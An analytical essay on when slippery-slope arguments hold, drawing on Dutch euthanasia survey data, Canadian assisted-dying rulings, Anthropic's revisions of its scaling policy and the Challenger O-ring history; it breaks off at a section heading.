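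A common mistake is to count the whole risk of B against A. In the first case, this would put the expected harm from A at 35 and lead someone to reject a worthwhile step, even though most of that risk would remain if she rejected it. The opposite mistake is to ignore the slope because B is unlikely. If the harm from B were 10,000 instead of 100, raising its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to cancel the value of A. Nobody can estimate the effect of one AI release that precisely. Refusing the release might also raise the risk by a tenth of a point, for example by leaving the market to a less careful company, so very high stakes are not automatically a reason to reject A.

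Comparing those who took A with those who did not can also mislead. Suppose there are 100 reckless companies and 100 careful ones. Half of the reckless companies and a tenth of the careful ones will reach B whether or not they take A. If 80 reckless companies and 20 careful ones take A, then 42 of the 100 companies that took A will reach B, compared with 18 of the 100 that did not. The gap is 24 percentage points, even though A had no effect. The test therefore compares what the same company would do with and without A. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so at least one has to be estimated.

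### Multiplying along a chain

Many slippery slope arguments involve several steps. If there are five, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The ending can therefore be unlikely even when every step sounds likely. Multiplying the probabilities is a useful check on a persuasive critic, but it can mislead in several ways.

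The calculation is correct only if each 80 percent is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Steps often share a cause. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of fierce competition, which would push a company through all five steps, and that without it the company would take none of them. Each step, considered alone, then has an 80 percent chance, and so does reaching the end. The steps may also get easier as they go on, as in the loss of control that Walton describes, so the early ones would be a poor guide to the later ones.

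There may also be other routes to B. With two independent routes, each with a 33 percent chance of success, the chance of B is about 55 percent. A skeptic can also make almost any future look improbable by dividing the path into more steps. Ten steps at 80 percent each give only an 11 percent chance of B, but if five of them are certain to happen once the other five do, those five should be counted at 100 percent, and the chance is still 33 percent.

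Even a correct product estimates only how likely A is to lead to B along one route. The counterfactual test also requires an estimate of how likely B would be without A.

### Why AI is a hard case

AI capabilities would probably keep rising after almost any single decision, because developers buy more computing power, researchers find better algorithms, and competition pushes companies to keep up. If a company releases a model close to a capability threshold, and two years later AI systems run most of its research with little oversight, these forces might have caused both.

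Page calls a process outcome-dependent if what happens in a given period depends on what happened earlier, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run result also depends on what happened earlier. Page's example supposes that the westward expansion of the United States was unstoppable. The discovery of gold near Sutter's Mill in California affected which regions filled up first, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California without it. Similarly, a particular release might affect which company reaches a dangerous capability first, and in which year, without affecting whether anyone ever reaches it.

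When B happens can still matter, because if A brings B forward by two years, everyone has two fewer years to prepare. A critic can allow for this by asking how much A changes the chance that B happens by a set date, such as the end of 2028.

How much the trend explains also depends on which B the critic means. More computing power can explain why a model is able to help a novice make a biological weapon, but not why a company released that model without classifiers or rewrote the policy that required them. Competition might explain those decisions, but each company's releases are part of the pressure on the others, so competition is not an outside force.

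The answer can therefore change with the number of companies deciding. Suppose five companies each have an even chance of taking A, independently of one another, and B will happen if at least one of them does. If one company refuses, B still has a 94 percent chance of happening. Taking A adds only 6 percentage points, so each company can truthfully say that its own choice makes little difference. But if all five refuse together, the chance of B falls to zero.

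People can also be too quick to conclude that B was coming anyway. Volokh observes that once a law exists, people easily assume that powerful social forces had made it inevitable, even when an earlier decision made the difference. Executives who have just abandoned a safeguard have an additional reason to favor that explanation.

### Four tests

Since nobody can rerun history, the evidence for a slope has to be indirect. Four questions help to distinguish a slope from a trend:

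- Would B have come anyway? If B was already becoming more common before A, and continued at the same pace afterward, A probably added little.
- Does A appear among the reasons people gave for B? A court that cites an earlier ruling leaves a record of the connection. Such records are imperfect, because people may cite A as an excuse or fail to notice its influence.
- Does turning back cost more after A? A step that people can cheaply reverse leaves them nearly as free to refuse B as they were before. In Arthur's engine market, each sale makes a return harder.
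- Did others take A without reaching B? If many did, A does not lead to B by itself, though it may still raise the odds. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but smoking greatly increases the risk. It is also worth looking for people who reached B without taking A.

These tests can give different results for the same case. For example, a step might be easy to reverse but still change people's minds, or it might be hard to reverse but not lead to anything worse.

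### Life-ending without request in the Netherlands

A prediction about euthanasia is one of the few slippery slope predictions with decades of measurements. In the Netherlands, euthanasia means a doctor ending a patient's life at the patient's request. Opponents have long warned that if the law allows this (A), doctors will also end the lives of patients who have not asked to die (B). The Netherlands legalized euthanasia in 2002, and researchers there have been measuring B since 1990.

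For the most recent survey, the Dutch statistics office (CBS) took a random sample of death certificates from August to November 2021 and scaled the results up to the whole year, according to its *Deaths by medical end-of-life decision; age, cause of death*. Researchers sent each doctor a questionnaire, which the doctor could answer anonymously. They asked whether the patient had died from a drug that a doctor had provided with the explicit aim of hastening death, and whether the patient had explicitly requested this. If the doctor answered yes to the first question and no to the second, the researchers counted the death as life-ending without explicit request. They avoided the word "euthanasia" because doctors use it in different ways. Researchers have asked the same questions since 1990.

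| Survey year | Life-ending without explicit request (share of all deaths) | Euthanasia (share of all deaths) | Deaths studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5,197 |
| 1995 | 0.7% | 2.4% | 5,146 |
| 2001 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 5,617 |
| 2005 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 9,965 |
| 2010 | 0.2% | 2.8% | 6,861 |
| 2015 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 7,661 |
| 2021 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 3,718 |

Doctors were already ending lives without a request (B) before the law, and they did so less often afterward. The estimate fell from roughly 1,000 deaths in 1990 to 517 in 2021, although the total number of deaths rose by a third. Critics who made the slope argument had predicted a rise, though these figures don't prove that the law caused the fall.

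Legal tolerance of euthanasia in the Netherlands began before 2002, which complicates the comparison. The country set up a reporting procedure in 1993, and prosecutors generally left doctors who followed the guidelines alone, as van der Heide, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and colleagues note in *End-of-Life Practices in the Netherlands under the Euthanasia Act*. The 1995 and 2001 surveys were therefore done after the country had already taken much of step A. Only the 1990 survey came before the reporting procedure, and no survey shows how common B was before 1990.

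The 2021 figure is also uncertain. The response rate among doctors was 29 percent, down from 78 percent in 2015, and the estimate of 517 deaths rests on nine cases. In three of these, the doctor had discussed hastening death with the patient earlier, and in two more the doctor knew of a wish but had not discussed it. Doctors who gave reasons cited pain and other symptoms, no prospect of improvement, and the wishes of patients or families, and none mentioned the euthanasia law. This is weak evidence against a slope, because a doctor explaining why a patient's suffering had to end would be unlikely to mention a change in the law, even if it had affected her sense of what was acceptable.

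Turning back has remained possible in at least one respect. The law covers only life-ending on request, so it does not protect doctors who act without one. But enforcement has been sparing. The first prosecution under the law reached the Supreme Court only in 2020, and it concerned how doctors should treat a patient's advance written request.

We cannot tell from the Dutch figures whether B would have declined without legalization. Comparison with other countries should be feasible, because researchers elsewhere have borrowed the Dutch questionnaire. *International changes in end-of-life practices over time*, a systematic review, found 39 surveys covering whole jurisdictions, of which 22 used methods similar enough to compare. But the review could not fully separate practices by legal status, because the original studies did not allow it. A good test would also need surveys from before and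 after each country's law, and surveys from countries that never passed one.

Critics read the same surveys differently. In *Netherlands*, Schadenberg (2025), director of the campaign group Euthanasia Prevention Coalition, regards deaths without request and under-reporting as lasting problems. He says doctors failed to report 22 percent of assisted deaths in 2021. Official review committees received 7,666 reports that year, according to the Dutch Ministry of Health's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2022). That is 22 percent fewer than the total of 9,799 deaths in which doctors gave drugs to hasten death. Excluding deaths without an explicit request lowers the gap to about 17 percent, which still means the review system misses a substantial number of cases.

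Some of the gap may arise because doctors who think of an act as sedation are unlikely to report it as euthanasia. *Classification of end-of-life decisions by Dutch physicians* used the 2015 survey to examine 851 deaths in which doctors had given drugs with the explicit aim of hastening death. When patients had requested this, doctors described 17 percent of the cases as palliative or terminal sedation.

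Critics can also explain the fall in B by a shift to sedation. The bioethics news site BioEdge (2025) suggests that some doctors may have replaced life-ending without request with continuous deep sedation, which keeps a patient unconscious until death. Doctors used it in 18.3 percent of all deaths in 2015, according to *End-of-Life Decisions in the Netherlands over 25 Years* (2017). If just under 3 in every 100 of those cases were in fact life-ending without request, they would account for the whole fall from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. The questionnaire gives some protection against such relabelling, because researchers classify each death by the doctor's stated aim, unless doctors have also come to describe their aims differently.

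The critics have better evidence if B is the growth of euthanasia itself. Its share of deaths tripled between 2005 and 2021. Over the same period, the share of requests that doctors carried out rose from 37 to 67 percent, and since 2015 that change has contributed more to the growth than any increase in the proportion of dying patients who ask. BioEdge quotes Agnes van der Heide, one of the survey researchers, who warns that people may feel more inclined to request assisted dying as it becomes more normal. Supporters of the law may see the same growth as doctors respecting more patients' wishes. Euthanasia was also growing before the law, from 1.7 percent of deaths in 1990 to 2.6 percent in 2001.

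## How one exception becomes a precedent for the next

A precedent is an earlier decision that people use to guide a later one. It can create a slippery slope from step A to outcome B because anyone who wants B can point to A and ask what the difference is. That question is harder to avoid when those deciding on B must follow the earlier decision.

### Where precedent binds and where it persuades

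In countries such as Canada and the United States, lower courts must follow the rulings of higher courts. Only the reasoning a court needed to reach its result is binding, so later judges may disregard remarks it made in passing. They can also decline to follow the earlier case if it differs from theirs in a way that matters. A supreme court can overrule its own precedents, but it usually requires a strong reason.

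Legislatures and companies have more freedom to reverse earlier decisions. A parliament can repeal its predecessor's laws, and a company's board can quickly rewrite its policy. Earlier decisions still influence them, because people with limited time look at what others have done. Volokh describes this habit among judges in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*. If courts have imposed liability in four similar situations, a judge not bound by those rulings may quickly conclude that liability is the rule for everything in between. The same judge would examine a single ruling that went far beyond the others much more carefully.

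Judges habitually defend their decisions as faithful to precedent, and Volokh thinks this can lead them to play down, even to themselves, how much they have widened a rule. The same could happen in a company. Managers who release a model with one safeguard unfinished have a strong incentive to describe the release as a normal application of the policy, which makes it easier to cite as a precedent for the next exception.

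### How a rule changes opinions

Volokh's attitude-altering slope works by changing people's beliefs. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 Supreme Court case that let police record, without a warrant, the phone numbers a person dialed. In 2001, Congress considered letting the government track email addresses and web visits in a similar way. Supporters said this was just like recording phone numbers, and opponents said parts of it were more intrusive. Hardly anyone asked whether the 1979 decision had been right. The court had ruled only that the practice was constitutional, but people on both sides treated it as proper.

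Some people may have confused what is legal with what is right. But Volokh argues that it can be reasonable to treat a law as evidence, a shortcut he calls the is-ought heuristic. Someone who knows little about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, might infer that it is dangerous because Congress banned it, presumably after consulting experts.

He expects the effect to be stronger when many people have no firm view of the subject, when they weigh considerations case by case instead of following an ideology, when they trust the institution that made the rule, and when the question seems to call for expertise. He presents these as plausible but unproven conjectures. AI safety policy meets the first and last conditions fairly well. Trust varies more, and people who regard a company's policy as public relations will learn little about right and wrong from a change in it.

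An attempt to start such a slope can also fail. Volokh quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total ban on guns and valued a ban on assault weapons mainly because it would "desensitize the public" before confiscation. Congress banned many assault weapons in 1994 but let the ban lapse ten years later, and confiscation never followed.

### How equal treatment extends a rule

In an equality slope, allowing A can lead people to allow B even if nobody's opinion of B improves. Once A is allowed, refusing B looks arbitrary or unfair, and people who dislike B may accept it because they dislike unequal treatment more.

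The US Supreme Court's 2020 ruling in *Espinoza v. Montana Department of Revenue* shows how one exception can become a precedent for the next. Montana gave tax credits for donations to private-school scholarships but barred families from using the scholarships at religious schools. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a state "need not subsidize private education", but that once it does, it cannot exclude schools solely because they are religious. A voter who wanted aid only for secular private schools could therefore end up with aid for religious ones too.

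Withdrawing A from everyone can also restore equality. Montana's supreme court did this when it struck down the whole scholarship program. An equality slope is therefore most powerful when people see A as a right or depend on it.

### Assisted dying in Canada

In February 2015, in *Carter v. Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the criminal ban on assisted dying for competent adults who clearly consented and whose "grievous and irremediable" condition caused suffering they found intolerable. The federal government had warned of a slippery slope. The court replied that it should not assume safeguards would fail, and that controversial Belgian cases involving minors or psychiatric disorders fell outside its reasoning.

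Parliament then wrote a narrower law. From June 2016, patients could have an assisted death only if their natural death had become "reasonably foreseeable". Jean Truchon, who had cerebral palsy, and Nicole Gladu, who had post-polio syndrome, were suffering severely but did not qualify because they were not close enough to death.

They challenged the requirement, and in September 2019 Justice Christine Baudouin of the Quebec Superior Court ruled in their favor. Her main reason was that *Carter* had made the right depend on a patient's suffering and consent, not on how soon the patient would die. She also found that the requirement violated the constitutional guarantee of equality by discriminating against Truchon because of his physical disability. The federal government did not appeal.

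In March 2021, Canada's Parliament removed, nationwide, the requirement that a patient's natural death be reasonably foreseeable. It added safeguards for patients who were not near death, including an assessment period of at least 90 days. The law still excluded people whose only condition was a mental illness. After senators argued that this too was discriminatory, Parliament gave the exclusion an end date. It has since postponed that date, and in 2024 moved it to March 2027. Health Canada counted 15,343 assisted deaths in 2023, of which 622, about 4 percent, were among people whose natural death was not reasonably foreseeable.

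The link between *Carter* and *Truchon* is unusually clear, since Baudouin relied on *Carter* in her decision. But it is less clear that *Truchon* expanded eligibility. *Carter* never required patients to be near death, so one can see *Truchon* as restoring the original rule after Parliament narrowed it. The proposal to include mental illness is better evidence of a slippery slope, because it would go further than the cases the court had in mind when it decided *Carter* in 2015.

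Oregon's assisted dying law, in force since 1997, still requires a prognosis of six months or less, although the state no longer requires patients to live there. Oregon's voters created a limited permission by statute, while Canada's highest court recognized a constitutional right. A judge asked to extend a right has to explain why the next patient does not have it, whereas a legislature can decline to extend a permission without giving a reason.

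### How one case widens a category

Precedents may also change what people think a word covers. In three experiments, published in 2011 as *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford found evidence that when people accept a new case as belonging to a category, they revise their idea of where the category ends, and that this makes the next case easier to accept. They call this category boundary reappraisal.

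Suppose a festival's judges agree that a 10-minute film is short and a 60-minute film is not. They set the boundary halfway between the longest film they have accepted and the shortest they would clearly reject, so it starts at 35 minutes. If they make an exception for a 40-minute film, the boundary moves to 50, and a 45-minute film that they would have rejected before now seems to qualify. But the boundary can't pass 60 minutes as long as they still agree that a 60-minute film is too long. Clear examples of what a rule excludes can therefore limit a slide, even if nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies.

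The experiments support the mechanism but don't show how strong it is among company executives. Study volunteers have little at stake, while executives may gain from widening a category. Executives can also consult lawyers, written definitions and colleagues who remember why the rule exists.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy is a good test of these ideas because the company published each version. The first, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. When a skeptic complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, pointed to this passage and called the conditions very clear. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

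The main changes that bear on this promise appear in the table.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards fall behind, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic keeps the promise but replaces tests fixed in advance with a broader case that a model is far from a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reach the level below |
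| 2.2 | May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its ASL-3 security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic removes the general promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may still pause in cases the policy does not list |

GovAI notes that version 2.0 also widened the emergency exception to cover cases where rivals crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Several revisions made the policy stricter elsewhere. Version 2.1, for example, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons.

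One commenter on an online forum feared that version 2.1 was the start of a slippery slope, where Anthropic would find it easy to use smaller changes to alter rules it had previously said would apply. Eleven months later, the company removed the central promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still includes promises to delay, but only in particular competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which Anthropic described as mostly a clarification. The addition leaves Anthropic free to pause but gives outsiders no condition they can check.

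### Anthropic's reasons

Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high either, and longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action.

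Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy implied that the next safety levels would require protection against attacks by states. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Everyone involved therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could have severe consequences, and Karnofsky says this distorted the company's assessment of risk.

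This argument is serious because a threshold is useless if the consequences of crossing it are so severe that the people checking it can't bring themselves to find that a model has crossed it. But any promise with serious consequences creates the same incentive, and those consequences also make people prepare. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build much stronger defenses against misuse than it would otherwise have had. Mowshowitz worries that the company will invest too little in such precautions if it no longer faces the prospect of having to stop. Independent testers could reduce the incentive to misjudge a model while leaving the consequences in place, provided Anthropic did not choose them or decide whether to accept their findings.

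### The charge of broken faith

Many critics accepted that the old promise was unworkable but objected that people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who had questioned Anthropic about its intentions, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should still be held accountable for breaking its word. Another critic, commenting on Karnofsky's post, says people made career decisions based on the promise.

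The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh believes the promise may also have affected regulation. He says Anthropic and its staff used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider binding rules. If he is right, governments might have passed laws had Anthropic not made the promise it later broke. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, doubts this because the voluntary policies were meant to show regulators what could work. But he concedes that the company's early statements made its commitments sound much more ironclad than they were.

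Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misleading impression. He points out that the policy always allowed revision, and he is surprised that critics have offered so few specifics about who promised what to whom. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said that no one would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors were "blazing ahead".

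GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They think removing the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny. But they had never thought the company likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and began publishing more about models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund's verdict depends on what the company does next. There is some early evidence that nonbinding goals can still work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards nearly three months early.

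Anthropic has also paused after dropping its promise to do so, halting general releases, as Eadicicco reported. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether this pause meets his test depends on its length and cost, but it is already evidence against the simplest prediction, that a company that drops a promise to pause will no longer pause.

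### Did small revisions lead to the large one?

As the forum warning predicted, a large change followed several small ones, but versions 2.1 and 2.2 probably didn't cause it. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff were already discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, two months before version 2.1. Karnofsky joined full-time that month, and by February 2026 he had been pushing for the change for about a year. The smaller revisions may have made the company more comfortable with the idea, but they cannot have started it.

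Anthropic cited competitors, ambiguous tests and safeguards that it could not provide alone as reasons for revising the policy. Earlier exceptions were not prominent among the reasons people gave. Karnofsky relied on an older precedent. The policy had allowed revision from the beginning, and its exceptions had always acknowledged that rivals might not follow. Version 1.0 may be a better candidate for the first step, because it combined a dramatic promise with an easy way to change it.

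OpenAI also revised its framework in 2025 but kept its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. Revising a safety policy therefore does not inevitably lead a company to drop its strongest promise, although one partial comparison cannot show whether revisions make this more likely.

The slippery-slope argument is stronger if the first step is the removal of the promise. Anthropic's board could not restore the trust that went with the old wording simply by reinstating it. Habryka argues that nobody can now accuse the company of breaking a commitment if it fails to follow version 3.0, because it has explained so thoroughly that these are not commitments. Later changes may therefore be easier to make. Anthropic's policy page shows that it revised the policy four more times by July 2026, after publishing only five versions in the first two and a half years. These revisions did not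 necessarily loosen the policy, but they give outsiders more to check.

### Whether rivals followed

GovAI fears that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its new reporting. Many of them modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so conditions seem to favor an attitude-altering slope. If a company known for caution calls a promise unrealistic, others may conclude that it is. Executives elsewhere can also make an equality argument by asking why they should accept a restriction that Anthropic has rejected.

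Anthropic's account of its influence makes this fear more credible. The company says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies often become more interested in it. Recruits can no longer name the promise to pause. If good practices spread this way, abandoning one should weaken the pressure on other companies.

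OpenAI's conduct does not fit neatly with this prediction. In April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It said it rewrote its framework in August 2026 because its systems had outgrown it, which would have been a reason to do so whatever Anthropic had done. If a rival does now weaken a promise, a critic would still need to show that Anthropic's example influenced the decision. Karnofsky hopes other companies will make similar changes, so he would not regard every such case as a failure.

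### Stated reasons and rules against loosening

A judge can keep an exception from spreading by explaining which facts justified it, which gives later judges a basis for refusing cases that lack them. Declaring that a decision sets no precedent works less well. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the US Supreme Court said its reasoning was "limited to the present circumstances", but lower courts have cited it anyway. An AI company that releases a model before finishing a safeguard could similarly record why this model was different, what would disqualify the next one, and when the exception expires.

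The other remedy is to make a rule harder to loosen than to tighten. Under the US Clean Water Act, when regulators renew a discharge permit for a factory or other polluter, they generally may not weaken its limits. The law lists exceptions, such as when there is important new information, the original permit contained a technical mistake, or the polluter has properly installed and operated treatment equipment but still cannot meet the limit.

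Anthropic uses the same amendment procedure whether a change weakens a safeguard or strengthens it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. When *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* raised earlier concerns, a company spokesperson pointed to this procedure. The company could require the Trust's consent, or a public waiting period, only for changes that weaken a safeguard. It already applies a milder version of this rule to its roadmap of safety goals, saying it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot achieve it.

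A rule like this would also preserve mistakes. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive testing every three months. The company later extended the interval to six months because it found that three left teams too little time to improve their methods. This change formally loosened the policy but may have improved the tests. Someone would also have to decide whether a revision that drops one safeguard and adds another counts as loosening.

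Companies may respond to such rules by promising less. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious original policy if he had expected people to treat later retreats as dishonorable.

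## How departures from a rule come to seem normal

A rule can weaken because people remember earlier exceptions and cite them as precedent, or because they stop seeing the exceptions as exceptions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the second process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a rule because earlier ones did no visible harm. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a freezing morning in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

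### The O-ring record

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. But after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of about a twentieth of an inch.

In Vaughan's account, NASA responded with a routine that it repeated after later flights. Engineers formally reported the damage as a possible danger, investigated it, and found a cause. They worked on a fix and calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal. Managers then accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. After that decision, NASA expected some erosion, so when a shuttle came back with slightly more, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the design, which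 allowed none.

The damage got worse in 1985. In January, on the coldest launch up to then, gas blew past the first ring. NASA considered this tolerable because there was a second ring behind it. After a flight that April, engineers found that gas had burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight that followed, including Challenger's.

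The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the accident, noticed that the meaning of "safe" had changed. On one flight, gas had eroded a third of the way through the critical part of a ring, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor, even if the bridge is still standing.

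Vaughan did not think NASA's staff were careless. They followed every prescribed procedure. She told *Astronomy* that they fixed one problem after another until "accepting the failure was normal and routine for them". In *System Effects*, she explains that the warning signs were easy to miss because the shuttle was still an experimental vehicle, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so one more anomaly did not look like a signal of danger. Vaughan found the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had grown used to pieces of foam striking the vehicle during launch.

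### Whether the managers knew better

According to Psych Safety's summary, Vaughan argued that the launch was a mistake that came from conforming to the organization's norms, and that nobody knowingly risked lives. She disagreed with the official investigation and the press, which had blamed managers for knowingly overriding their engineers to stay on schedule.

The events of the night before the launch are hard to reconcile with this, because the people involved had been told plainly about the danger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching if the joints were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo the previous summer that a failed joint could cost lives. According to SmartBrief, the launch was 15 degrees colder than any before it. During the call with NASA,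 a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection.

Vaughan argues that the engineers' evidence looked weak to people who had spent years accepting damaged rings. The engineers' charts showed damage on a flight at 53°F, but also on one at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain it. The charts left out the flights with no damage. Including them would have made the pattern much clearer, since all four launches with joints at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. The engineers had also approved earlier flights with eroded rings, which made their new limit look inconsistent. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe.

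Vaughan's theory explains very well why erosion had stopped alarming anyone. It is less convincing about the night before the launch, when the engineers raised a new and explicit objection. But the managers asked them to prove that a launch would be unsafe, although NASA usually made contractors prove that it would be safe. Schedule pressure may explain why the managers wanted to launch, while years of accepted damage help to explain why they thought it reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who objected.

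Evidence drawn from disasters is also biased. Engineers accept small anomalies in aircraft, power stations and software all the time, usually without a catastrophe. Vaughan shows how accepting anomalies can lead to a bad decision, but a study that starts from a shuttle explosion can't show how often that happens.

### Experiments on gradual erosion

In laboratory experiments for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman had volunteers check other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. Some volunteers saw the estimates rise slowly over many rounds, and others saw them jump. Across four studies, volunteers were more likely to let inflated estimates pass if the inflation had been gradual.

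The 2009 paper's result needs independent confirmation because a Harvard investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct in work published in four other papers. The university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data, and the findings about the other papers do not show that the 2009 paper's data are false.

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues studied people's own cheating in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). Volunteers solved problems over three rounds and could lie about how many they had got right. For one group, the reward for each problem rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. Another group could gain by cheating only in the last round, when the reward was also $2.50. About 60 percent of the first group cheated in that round, compared with about 30 percent of the second. The researchers found that people who had started small were better at excusing their cheating,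 and that the gradual increase had less effect on volunteers who had first been encouraged to think about avoiding mistakes.

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) looked for a biological cause. Eighty adults advised a partner about how much money was in a jar. When they could gain by misleading the partner, they exaggerated more as the experiment went on. They did not escalate when only the partner gained. The researchers scanned 25 of them and found that activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, fell as the lies continued. Larger drops in activity from one lie to the next tended to be followed by larger increases in the size of the following lie. However, amygdala activity is only a rough guide to how uncomfortable someone feels.

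Köbis and colleagues found the reverse in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), which reports four experiments with a bidding game in which players could bribe an official. Players were more likely to pay a severe bribe if they could do so at once than if they had paid small ones first. The researchers suggested that some corruption resembles a steep cliff more than a slippery slope. One possible reason is that people can explain away a single bad act more easily than a long series of them.

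These experiments are weaker evidence about NASA or AI companies than their titles suggest. Welsh and Garrett studied people who lied for money, but the Challenger engineers were not lying, and they wrote down the anomalies they found. Gino and Bazerman's study is the closest match because its volunteers judged someone else's conduct against what they had just seen, but its data are the hardest to trust. The case for normalization in organizations therefore still depends mostly on histories such as Vaughan's.

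### Anthropic's late evaluation

When Anthropic announced version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had also replaced some placeholder tests with different ones, and in some tests it had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better.

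In the new version, the company also moved from three-month to six-month testing. It had also not tested a safety margin that the original policy called for, and it amended the policy to acknowledge this.

The company found a departure from the rule, reviewed it, judged it harmless and loosened the rule. These steps resemble NASA's, but an organization that is learning sometimes takes them too. The company's disclosure doesn't show whether it was learning or repeating NASA's pattern, since NASA also documented its anomalies thoroughly.

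A better way to judge the change is by whether the new rule still serves the old one's purpose. The three-month interval existed to catch improvements that developers make after the main training, such as better tools. If, every four months, such improvements doubled the length of the tasks a model could complete, that length would grow by about 70 percent over a three-month gap but by more than 180 percent over a six-month gap. Giving teams more time to improve their tests would count as learning if the later tests were good enough to make up for the longer gap. Outsiders could check this by comparing the earlier and later tests.

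The standard the company applies to the next lapse also matters. Suppose a later round finishes six months and three days after the last one. It is three days late under the new rule but more than three months late under the old one. A company that has learned from experience can still explain why the original limit was wrong, but if the staff have forgotten the shorter limit, nobody will ask for an explanation.

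By these tests, the late evaluation is a poor example of normalization. The three-day delay was about 3 percent of the original interval, far too little to explain why the company doubled it, and the replacement tests may well have been better. The safety margin is more troubling because the company changed that rule to match what it had done. The reassurance that its models were still "sufficiently far from the thresholds" is also weaker than it sounds, because the company reached that conclusion with methods that, by its own account, may have understated what some models could do.

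### Models that entered real systems

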